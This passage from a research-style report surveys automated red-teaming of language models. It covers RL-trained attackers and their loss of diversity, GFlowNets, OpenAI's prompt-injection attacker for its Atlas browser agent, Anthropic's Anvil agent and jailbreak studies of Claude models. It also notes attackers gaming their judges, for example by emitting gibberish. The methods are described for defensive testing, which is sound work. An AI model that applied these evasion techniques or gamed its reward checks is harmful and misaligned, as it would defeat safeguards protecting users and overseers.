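*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this result for single actions, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same formula for whole strategies. Suppose the attacks on the publisher's filter fall into eleven families, all equally likely at the start. One family earns an average reward of 0.9, and the other ten earn an average of 0.8 each.

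| β | Share of the best family | Share of each other family | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 8.9% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 21.4% | 7.9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 93.7% | 0.63% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 0.0045% | 0.90 |

With β at 0.5, the best family accounts for about 11% of attempts, barely more than its equal share of 9%. With β at 0.02, it accounts for about 94%. The attacker loses most of its variety, while its average reward rises from 0.81 to 0.89. If β is halved to 0.01, each of the other families comes up only once in about 22,000 attempts, although they all work nearly as well as the best.

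The penalty keeps some probability on every attempt that the starting model might write, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that this prevents mode collapse. But a probability of one in 22,000 is too small to be much use to a defender. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more usefully describes maximizing average reward as the source of the pressure to collapse, and the penalty as only opposing that pressure and needing careful tuning. Even careful tuning may not be enough. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several values of β and found none that gave both effective and varied attempts. A large β kept the attacker close to a starting model that was bad at red-teaming.

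The formula also shows why reinforcement learning has trouble finding new ideas. Suppose the starting model writes a post whose first letters spell GARDENER once in a million attempts. If β is 0.02 and such a post earns 0.1 more reward than the others, it becomes 148 times as likely relative to them, which is still only about one in 7,000. Training also can't reward the trick until the attacker happens to write a post that uses it.

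However, when the reward is a plain pass or fail and the same text always gets the same result, all successful attempts earn the same reward. With a small β, the best possible attacker would then write them in roughly the same proportions as the starting model did. In the publisher's case, if the rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 were the shares of posts in each family that succeed, the best family would make up only about 10% of attempts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may be unable to represent this ideal mixture. When β is small, training then pushes the model towards something it can represent, so an attacker can collapse into writing the same few successful texts over and over even when the objective doesn't require it.

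### How much a trained attacker narrows

Recent experiments with pass-or-fail rewards and a β of 0.005 did narrow the attacker's range of attempts. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller model that was learning to refuse the successful attempts. Before and during training, the attacker wrote eight attempts for each of 26 test goals. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attempts at the same goal and divided it by the distance for the untrained attacker. A score of 1 means the attempts are as varied as they were before training.

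After 24 updates, the three runs had diversity scores between 0.61 and 0.63. The attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58% to 85% of the goals, compared with at most 4% before training. In two of the runs, the diversity score first rose to 1.41 and 1.66, so a defender who checked it only early would have seen no problem. The attempts also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attempts of similar length, the scores were 0.68 to 0.72, which suggests that length accounts for about a fifth of the apparent loss.

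One possible cause of this narrowing is the target's own training, which might block all but a few kinds of attempt. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using a target that never changed. The attacker still narrowed, and sooner. After 12 updates its diversity score was 0.50, compared with 0.89 against a target that was learning, though by the 24th update the scores were 0.52 and 0.55 respectively. The difference in timing could be chance, because each experiment was run only once and the two runs had already diverged before the target's first update, when their set-ups were still identical. An attacker with half the learning rate had a score of 0.71, but it was also less successful.

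Late in the run with the learning target, between 83% and 88% of the training attempts opened with the same four words. These attempts succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. The publisher's example had the same 10-point gap, and here too the attacker had mostly abandoned approaches that worked about half the time. Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward, which counted only success, but did not test this explanation by changing the reward.

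### Paying for novelty

The simplest remedy is to change the reward. Suppose the publisher deducts 0.01 from a post's reward for every earlier post from the same attack family. After ten posts, the best family's lead of 0.1 is gone, and the attacker has an incentive to try the others.

Real attempts aren't sorted into families, so Hong and colleagues compared each attempt with all the earlier ones. They used two novelty bonuses, one for different wording and one for different meaning, measured with embeddings. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Randomness alone isn't enough, because an attacker can keep choosing at random among the same five attempts. The novelty bonuses discourage this by shrinking each time the attacker repeats itself.

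In tests, the attacker trained with these bonuses was at least as successful as one trained without them, and its attempts varied more in wording and meaning. It had only 137 million parameters, but it found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama 2-chat 7B, a model trained to avoid them. That number is probably too high, because the judge rewarded some harmless replies. Several of the published examples are polite, confused refusals, including one that calls college football "not a real or possible activity".

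An attacker can also earn a novelty bonus without trying a new kind of attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make attempts look different, and introduced a length penalty. *CoFiBreak* (2026) trains an attacker to work over several turns of conversation, with separate rewards for varied strategy and varied content.

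### Sampling in proportion to reward

A second remedy is to train the attacker to write each attempt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize the average reward. In the publisher's example, the best family would then get 0.9 / 8.9, or about 10% of attempts, and the others 9% each. Models trained this way are called generative flow networks, or GFlowNets.

Sampling attacks strictly in proportion to their reward wastes attempts on attacks that don't work. If there were also a hundred useless families that the judge scored at 0.05 instead of 0, they would together take 36% of the attempts. Raising every reward to the tenth power gets rid of them but also increases the best family's share to about 25%, and higher powers bring back the collapse. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained a GFlowNet attacker and found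 the method too sensitive to how sharply the reward peaks. It therefore used the GFlowNet only to collect good prompts, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them.

Another difficulty is that turning rewards into probabilities requires the total reward of all possible attempts, which nobody can calculate. Earlier methods estimate this total during training, and bad estimates can themselves cause collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the estimate by comparing attempts in pairs. If one attempt has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.4, the attacker should write the first twice as often, whatever the total is. The method ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to attempts that contain very improbable words. The last rule matters because the judge scored some gibberish at 0.2 or 0.3. Without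 any protection against gibberish, the attacker learned to write it and found no successful attacks.

Kwon and colleagues had each method produce 1,024 attempts against a small open model. They then grouped the successful attempts by similarity and counted the groups.

| Method tested by Kwon and colleagues | Attempts that succeeded | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
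| The same with a novelty bonus | 37% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |

Standard reinforcement learning produced about 940 successful attempts, but only three distinct attacks. The novelty bonus did much worse here than in Hong and colleagues' tests, perhaps because its weight needs tuning for each model and task, as they had warned. Rainbow Teaming, the evolutionary search with a fixed grid of categories and styles, ranked between the two GFlowNets. The exact counts depend on how similar two attempts must be to count as one attack, but that choice can't explain a difference as large as 3 versus 134.

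### Choosing the goal first

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. One harmless goal was to get the target to urge the user to exercise daily, and the test was whether the reply did so. They then trained the attacker to attempt whichever goal it was given. Because the goals came from outside the training loop, the attacker couldn't narrow their range.

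The model could still use the same trick for every goal, so the team had it make five attempts in a row and rewarded it for making each one different from the earlier ones. They removed the part of each attempt's embedding that reflected the goal and compared what was left, which they called style, so that a change of topic would not count as a change of tactics.

They multiplied the rewards for success and difference instead of adding them, so an attempt had to do well on both to get a high reward. An attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 for both, but its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

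The team trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and measured diversity from embeddings, with higher numbers meaning more variety.

| Attacker tested by Beutel and colleagues | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
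| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts in a row | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of standard reinforcement learning, but its overall diversity was about seven times as high. The success rates in the table come from a general classifier for harmful content, not from tests of whether the attackers achieved their assigned goals. By the goals' own tests, the attackers with separate goals succeeded 15% of the time when they made single attempts and 3% when they made several. Their reward was an average of the general classifier's score and the result of the goal's own test, and they had mostly learned to raise the classifier's score.

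A second experiment used only the goals' own tests and had the attackers write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone, and kept nearly all of its overall diversity (0.20 against 0.23). Separate goals seem to help most when an attacker has to pursue them to earn its reward.

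An attacker that takes its goal as an input might also work on goals it never saw in training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training raised the model's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. On some of the new goals, success peaked early and then fell, which suggests the attacker was overfitting to its training goals. A diversity bonus improved success on new goals under one training setup but made training fail completely under another. Each result comes from a single run.

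### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

The best-known use of a trained attacker on a commercial product also concerns prompt injection. ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to hijack this agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

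An attack like this may succeed or fail only after dozens of steps, so a reward at the end gives the attacker very little to learn from. OpenAI therefore let the attacker test drafts while still reasoning about an attempt. The attacker can send a draft to a program that simulates the agent's response and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. It can then revise the draft and repeat the process several times before choosing a final version.

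OpenAI counts its attacker's access to the agent's reasoning as an advantage over real attackers, who can't see it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find some of what this attacker finds. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it suits tasks with late and infrequent rewards, and partly because the attacker improves whenever its underlying language model does.

According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This suggests that trained attackers can do more than repeat what people already know, though much of the novelty could have come from a strong starting model. The attacker's discoveries led OpenAI to retrain the agent and release the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI's account includes no success rates or measure of diversity, so readers cannot tell whether the attacker found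 many different weaknesses or many versions of a few.

### What training costs

Training an attacker takes far more hardware than an evolutionary search, which does not change the attacker model's weights and can use someone else's model through rented access. Padmakumar and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors, half of them to run the judge. Each pass through the training data took about 15 hours, and their best attacker needed three passes, or about 720 processor-hours.

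Training also takes many queries. Each of Tava's runs sent 36,864 training attempts to the target, nearly four times as many as one of Mitra's evolutionary runs on the Gemma models. These attempts also find failures during training. Even the least successful run produced about 6,400 successful attempts, which would have taken some 150,000 attempts at the success rate of about 4% typical of the first few updates. But many of the successes were probably variations on a few ideas, so they are less useful to a defender looking for different weaknesses than the count suggests.

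Once trained, the attacker model only has to generate text for each new attempt. Training one is therefore worthwhile for a company that will test the same system against many goals, but not for a single test of a system that is about to change.

How well an attacker works on other systems varies. Kwon and colleagues tried attacks developed against their original target on four other models. Stable-GFlowNet's count of distinct attacks fell from 134 to between 35 and 90, while Rainbow Teaming, which had found 33 on the original target, found between 15 and 69. Stable-GFlowNet, the trained attacker, still found more on all four models, but only 1.1 to 2.4 times as many, down from four times on the original target. Prompting a language model with a few examples found 78 distinct attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, compared with 90 for Stable-GFlowNet, but only 4 on Qwen3-4B, compared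 with 37. Because prompting needs no training, a defender can easily try it on a new target before training an attacker.

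## AI agents that run the whole search

A defender can also give the entire search to a language model that has had no special training as an attacker. The model gets a goal, a way to send messages to the target and somewhere to keep notes. Working as an agent, it decides which prompt to change and what to do with the result, whereas a fixed program made these decisions in most of the searches described so far. It reads the target's replies, interprets them, and chooses whether to continue, go back or try a different idea.

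### From rewriting prompts to running experiments

Two algorithms from 2023 automated part of the search. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model reads the target's last refusal and rewrites its prompt. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes several versions of the prompt at once, and the program scores the replies, drops the weak branches and extends the strong ones. In both, a person fixed the procedure in advance, and the attacker model can't depart from it.

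Suppose the publisher of the detective novel sets an agent to work on the forum's filter. The agent never sees a score, only whether each post appears. It might send these four posts:

| Post | Features | Filter score (hidden from the agent) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | name, colonel | 6 | blocked |
| 2 | name | 4 | allowed, but gives nothing away |
| 3 | colonel | 2 | allowed, but gives nothing away |
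| 4 | colonel, hint | 3 | allowed, and reveals the murderer |

Posts 2 and 3 can't succeed, because neither connects the gardener to the crime. An evolutionary search would give them a fitness of 0 and discard them. The agent sends them to find out which part of post 1 caused the block. When both get through, it concludes that the filter blocks the combination, and it replaces the gardener's name with a mention of his muddy boots. It finds an evasion in four posts using only the labels, which gave the evolutionary search almost no guidance.

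An agent can also try features that nobody listed beforehand, such as spelling out GARDENER in the first letters of the lines. Whether it generates such ideas, and how good its conclusions are, depends on the model. A wrong guess in the notes can misdirect the search for hundreds of queries.

Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, go a level higher and evolve the attacking system itself instead of single prompts.

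### How Anvil works

Anthropic announced an agent of this kind, Anvil, in November 2026. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report on the announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes its design. Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic tool, the Investigator Agent. It starts several Claude sessions that work independently and in parallel against the target model and its classifiers. Researchers can give the sessions some starting ideas. Each session then reads the target's replies and adjusts its next messages, often over many turns.

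Running separate sessions partly protects against the collapse that affects plain evolutionary selection, since an early success in one session doesn't crowd out the others. But every session runs on Claude and probably shares its habits, much as the models in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment kept returning to theirs. The researchers' starting ideas are one way to make the sessions differ.

Anthropic wanted a faster search because an attacker can spend weeks or months on a model after its release, while the developer may have only hours or days to test the safeguards before it. The company had mostly relied on contractors and bug bounties, but serious weaknesses were becoming harder for those testers to find in the time available.

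Anthropic also had an older automated red-teamer, which could rewind a conversation and try again but lacked tools for probing the classifier's score and exploring more complex strategies. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks against guarded models, and the older system completed 75. Better tools may not explain the whole difference, because Anvil succeeds more often with stronger Claude models and the two systems may have used different ones.

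The defender's search depends on the underlying model, so it improves with every new model release without anyone redesigning it. Attackers can benefit in the same way, but they can't simply run a copy of Anvil on Anthropic's public service. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request. An outsider would need a capable model without such safeguards.

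### The contest with human testers

The main evidence for Anvil is a comparison with people. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal red-teaming system whose findings were more substantial overall than those of its bug bounties. It declared the goal met in an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic didn't name the system there, but the figures in the update match those later published for Anvil.

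The human submissions came from bounties on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Anthropic gave its automated system the same eight questions and ran it against three generations of production classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The most severe jailbreak the system found did better than the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied with it in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

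Comparing calendar time exaggerates Anvil's advantage over the human testers. In one of the bounties, testers worked a combined 430 hours over more than seven weeks, according to 智东西, which is equivalent to about one and a half people working full-time. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are also calendar time, with several sessions running at once. When compared at the same number of requests, which is fairer, Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average.

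The score of 23 out of 24 is also closer to the result of eight independent trials than of 24, because the same eight questions appear three times each and an approach that beats one generation of classifiers may well beat the next. Winning or tying all eight is still a clear victory.

Bounty testers submitted a few candidate universal jailbreaks in the latest round, and Anthropic also compared the best two with three from Anvil. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. This result matters more than another win on a single question, but five candidates are too few to establish how often Anvil or the testers would find a universal jailbreak.

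Anvil's largest reported advantage comes from a different test. Claude models write out private reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic runs classifiers to stop users from extracting it. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they obtained a substantial leak, about 235 times as many as the 435 Anvil needed. The first success in any search depends partly on luck, so that ratio alone is weak evidence. But after the same number of requests as the experts, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks, which luck can't explain. The worst leaks that Anvil and the experts obtained were about equally severe.

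The experts in that test took more than 27 hours to find their first leak, and 102,200 requests in 27 hours is about one a second, so they were presumably running scripts. The test therefore probably compared an agent with people using simpler automation. If so, Anvil's advantage was in choosing better requests rather than sending more.

In cybersecurity, outside experts attempted 22 of 24 combinations of task and guarded model and reported breaking 11, though only two of those met Anthropic's strict definition of success. Anvil broke all 24, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours to find its first success. Two expert teams had also searched for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but found none in over 225 hours and 42,000 requests.

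### What safeguards add to the cost of an attack

Success rate is a poor way to compare classifiers when an attacker eventually breaks nearly everything. If Anvil succeeds on 95% of tasks against both an old classifier and its replacement, the number of messages it needs against each can still show whether the replacement is better.

智东西 reports that safeguards raised the number of messages needed per task by up to 28 times in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, so a more typical increase is about tenfold. On the hardest set of tasks, which required the target to exploit old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task against Opus 5 with safeguards on.

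The extra messages matter mainly because each one gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. Suppose each message carries a one in a thousand chance that the operator detects the attack and closes the account. An attacker who needs 100 messages would finish 90% of the time, while one who needs 28 times as many would finish only 6% of the time. If the operator never looked at its logs, both would finish, and the classifiers would only have slowed the second attacker down. Attackers can also open new accounts, so the benefit depends on whether the operator can link those accounts.

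Anthropic used a similar measure to track improvements in the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. It counted the requests Anvil had to send before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. For Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 with an early version of the classifiers to 9,003 with the current one. For Fable 5.1, it rose from 1,254 to 3,764. Both numbers roughly tripled, but Anvil still needs fewer than half as many requests for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5.

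These numbers depend on both the target and Anvil. With a stronger Claude model, Anvil would probably need fewer messages to evade the same classifiers. A defender therefore has to keep the attacker fixed to compare classifiers over time, but has to use the strongest attacker available to estimate the current danger. As stronger attackers become available, the defender will need separate series of measurements for the two purposes.

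### An outside study with simpler attackers

Researchers outside the company have tested related Claude models with much simpler methods. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and later Fable 5.1 through their standard API, without access to scores or internals. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an open model with its refusals removed served as the attacker.

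The study covered four attack families. TAP and PAIR work as described above, with TAP limited to three rounds. The third family rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive and does not use the target's reply. The fourth applies the same six disguises to every request. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

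| Attack family tested by Franco | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR figures cover only part of the collection. The original version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), appeared in June and used a majority vote of three judges. Its highest rates were 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. One of those judges confirmed almost everything it reviewed, and the stricter panel lowered the rates but did not change the overall pattern.

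Adaptive search succeeded far more often than fixed disguises, but the table exaggerates the gap. Franco counted each disguise as a separate attempt, so every request adds six attempts to the bottom row. TAP counts as one attempt per request, even though it can send up to 36 prompts. The fixed disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if every success involved a different request, they worked on only 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. TAP was therefore at least eight times as effective per request, rather than the 50 times implied by the table. For Fable 5, the same correction reduces the gap from about 140 times to at least 23 times.

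It is less certain how much of TAP's success comes from adapting. Just over half of its successes against both Fable models came in the first round, when the attacker had little or no feedback from the target. Even without feedback, a language model that writes a new prompt for each request has an advantage over a fixed template. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite did almost as well as the whole tree search.

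Franco's conclusion that further rounds gain the attacker little may hold for a tree search that stops after three rounds and uses a model of about 30 billion parameters. But Anvil kept making progress over thousands of messages, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't hold for attackers in general. A defender who had tested Opus 4.8 only with TAP might have taken 8.5% as an upper limit, when it was closer to what a small model can do in a few tries.

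Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from returning no text. In the two families that all three models faced, Fable 5 returned text for only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models replied, TAP succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. A classifier may have stopped some of the exchanges that got no text, but the study counts all empty replies together. In cybersecurity, one of the areas that Fable 5's classifiers covered at launch, TAP succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Fable 5, compared with 11.4% against Opus 4.8.

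Fable 5.1's apparent decline from Fable 5 could come partly from the attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model and never reran Fable 5 with that model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, but success with persuasive rewrites rose 18-fold, while success with tree search in the child-safety category fell by almost half. A real difference between the two Fable models is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

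### When the developer tests its own system

Anthropic built Anvil, chose the questions, graded the jailbreaks and decided that it had met its own goal. It had reasons to want that outcome, since an in-house search is faster than a bounty and the goal was public. But the result also shows that three generations of its production classifiers failed against an automated attack within two days. The finding that Anvil broke the classifiers is easier to trust than the finding that it outperformed people, because a company has little to gain from inventing weaknesses in its own product.

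The second finding depends on the grading and on who the human testers were. Slightly generous grading would not overturn 23 wins out of 24, but the choice of testers could matter more. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an earlier round open by invitation to experienced red-teamers, so bounty testers need not be amateurs. However, the UK AI Security Institute's quick progress against Fable 5 showed that stronger opponents exist. Anvil's wins over Anthropic's bounty testers therefore don't establish that it would beat a government team.

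Anvil also works under conditions that few real attackers have. It runs on a Claude model without safeguards, has tools for probing the classifier's score and faces no risk of losing its account. These conditions help a defender find weaknesses, but they make Anvil's message counts a poor estimate, and probably an underestimate, of how many messages an outsider would need today.

Self-testing provides the weakest evidence when the search finds nothing. Outsiders can check a jailbreak by running it, but the value of a clean result depends on the quality of the search. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says more generally that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If Anvil fails to break a new classifier, the classifier may be strong, or it may have learned to stop only the attacks Claude tends to try. The second explanation is plausible because human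 testers had used several kinds of strategy that Anvil never found.

Outside testers with good access can help tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers several early versions of its classifiers. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, both before and after the classifiers went into service. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. Such evaluators could run an agent as well equipped as Anvil and grade the results themselves, which neither the bounty testers nor Franco could do.

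## Deciding what counts as a successful evasion

Every search relies on a judge to count its successes, and judges make mistakes. Rare mistakes that would hardly change the result of an ordinary test can make up most of a search's reported successes, because the program keeps whatever scores well, including harmless replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

### How a small error rate swamps the results

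Suppose a search makes a million attempts, of which 100 are real evasions. The judge correctly marks all 100 as successes but also marks 0.1% of the failures as successes, which adds about 1,000 false ones. The search reports about 1,100 successes, and only 9% of them are real.

This assumes that the judge's mistakes fall evenly across the attempts, but a search concentrates them. Suppose the judge on the publisher's forum mistakes posts that clear the gardener for posts that accuse him. "The gardener was in Leeds the night the colonel died" would then count as revealing the murderer. An evolutionary search would keep that post and vary it, and reinforcement learning would train the attacker to write more posts like it. A judge that is wrong about 0.1% of ordinary posts could be wrong about most of the posts the search ends up with.

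Random errors also mislead when the judge gives numerical scores. If every attempt deserves a 0.3 but the judge's scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of ten attempts will score about 0.45 and the best of 10,000 about 0.69, although all the attempts are equally good. Comparisons between each side's best attempts, like the one between automated search and bug bounties in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), therefore favour the side with more candidates unless someone grades the winners again.

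### Second judges, panels and human readers

The usual remedy is to guide the search with one judge and count the successes with another that the search has no access to. Suppose the second judge also passes 0.1% of failures. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it will pass only about one of the 1,000 false successes, and about 99% of the remaining successes will be real. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, 500 false successes will remain and only 17% of the total will be real. The second judge should therefore be as different from the first as possible.

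Franco used this arrangement to test Claude models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. A fast scoring model steered the attacks, and a panel of models reviewed every reply it flagged. One of the three judges on the June 2026 panel confirmed 99% to 100% of those replies. Two votes were enough, so in practice a reply needed only one vote from the other two judges. If those two each wrongly confirmed 10% of harmless replies, independently of each other, a panel whose third judge approved everything would wrongly confirm 19% of harmless replies, compared with 2.8% if the third judge had the same independent 10% error rate.

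Franco does not say which judge this was, but one of the three, Qwen3.7 Max, had already flagged the replies during the tree search, and a model is likely to repeat its own earlier verdicts. With the revised study's stricter panel of five, confirmed jailbreaks fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5.

Without any panel, some success rates would have been far too high. When PAIR, the method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, attacked Opus 4.8, the new panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies that the scoring model had flagged. Counting every flagged reply would have given a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.7%. PAIR also had the lowest share of confirmed replies against Fable 5. It could make up to 96 attempts per request, more than any other method in the study, and a longer search may find more of its judge's mistakes. However, PAIR also covered a different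 mix of requests.

The number of votes required can even change which model looks safer. These success rates combine the two methods that Franco ran against all three models:

| Votes required by Franco | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
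| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 under the two loosest rules and better under the others. The sharp drop in the last row comes largely from one judge, which rated 20% of the flagged replies harmful while the others rated between 58% and 67% harmful. When the vote must be unanimous, a reply doesn't count unless the strictest judge also rates it harmful. Franco kept each judge's votes, so the results can be recounted under a different rule without running the judges again.

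A panel that reviews only flagged replies can't recover evasions that the first judge missed. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model did the scoring, and the panel confirmed 94% of the replies the attacker flagged. The attacker may have been an accurate judge, or it may have flagged only the most obvious successes.

People can check reported successes with fairly little effort. In the example with 1,100 reports, someone who read 100 at random would probably find between 4 and 14 real evasions, enough to show that most of the reports are false. Looking for missed evasions the same way is impractical. If the judge had missed 100 among a million rejected attempts, reading 1,000 of the rejections would give only about a 10% chance of finding one. A better method is to add known evasions to the judge's queue and count how many it labels as successful.

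The judge has to read the whole reply. In a small sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal, a defence or an educational framing, and then supplied the harmful content. Automated judges often mark a reply as successful when it begins by agreeing but contains nothing harmful. Franco has not yet had people check a large sample, so the differences between the models are more reliable than the absolute rates.

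### Checking what the system did

When the target is an agent, a defender can check its actions directly. An agent might say it has emailed a secret when it has sent nothing, or send the secret without mentioning it.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, applied this idea to four automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks on AI agents and report which ones worked. Each service defines success differently, so the team recorded the services' reports separately and wrote its own checking program, called an oracle, for each scenario. In one scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review that a shopping agent will read, and who wants the agent to email them a customer's details. The oracle counts a success only if real customer data appears in an outgoing email. *GreyZone* tests agents rather than safety classifiers, but a defender searching for evasions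 by an agent could use the same kind of check.

The team ran each service three times on 46 scenarios in ten applications. The oracles confirmed success in 21.0% to 25.4% of each service's runs, and at least one of the four services succeeded in 18 scenarios. Three services tied at 35 successes out of 138 runs. Some scenarios gave partial credit, such as for leaking one of three secrets, and any credit counted as a success. The three tied services achieved the full goal in 29, 27 and 25 runs, a difference the success rate didn't show.

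Zhou and colleagues left out runs that broke down, because a timeout doesn't show that the agent resisted an attack. A valid run without a violation shows only that the service failed to demonstrate the attack within the test's limits of ten messages in a conversation or a single piece of planted text. No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving banking, smart homes or server management. Those agents may be well protected, or the services may have needed more attempts.

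Oracles have blind spots too. One that searches for an exact account number could miss the same number spelled out in words.

Even when an attack succeeds, the guarded model may not have carried it out. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a success counted only if the guarded model completed every step itself, so only two of the 11 successes reported by outside experts qualified. In the other nine, according to 智东西, a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, had written or run the attack code.

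The strict rule makes sense for testing a classifier, since a classifier can't block code that another model writes. But real attackers can combine models, and a guarded model that supplies the one step a helper model can't do has still contributed to the attack. A tester could measure that contribution by giving the helper the same task with and without access to the guarded model. Equal success rates would mean the guarded model added nothing. If the helper succeeds only with access, the classifier let something important through, even though under the strict rule this wouldn't count as a success.

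### Success rates and query budgets

Papers that agree on what counts as a success can still report success rates that are not comparable, because they allow different numbers of tries. If each try against the same system has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries, 63% in 100 and over 99% in 500.

A system can be stronger than another despite a higher reported attack success rate if attackers had more tries against it. Suppose one paper reports that attackers reached 5% of their goals with ten tries per goal, and another reports 30% with 100 tries per goal. If every try against a given system has the same chance of success, the first system fails on about 0.51% of tries and the second on about 0.36%.

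Even when the number of tries per goal is known, the average success rate per try doesn't always determine the share of goals reached, because some goals are harder than others. Suppose half the goals are impossible and each try at the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average is still 1% per try, but 100 tries per goal would reach 43% of the goals, compared with 63% if every try had a 1% chance. A paper can avoid this problem by reporting the share of goals reached after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries per goal.

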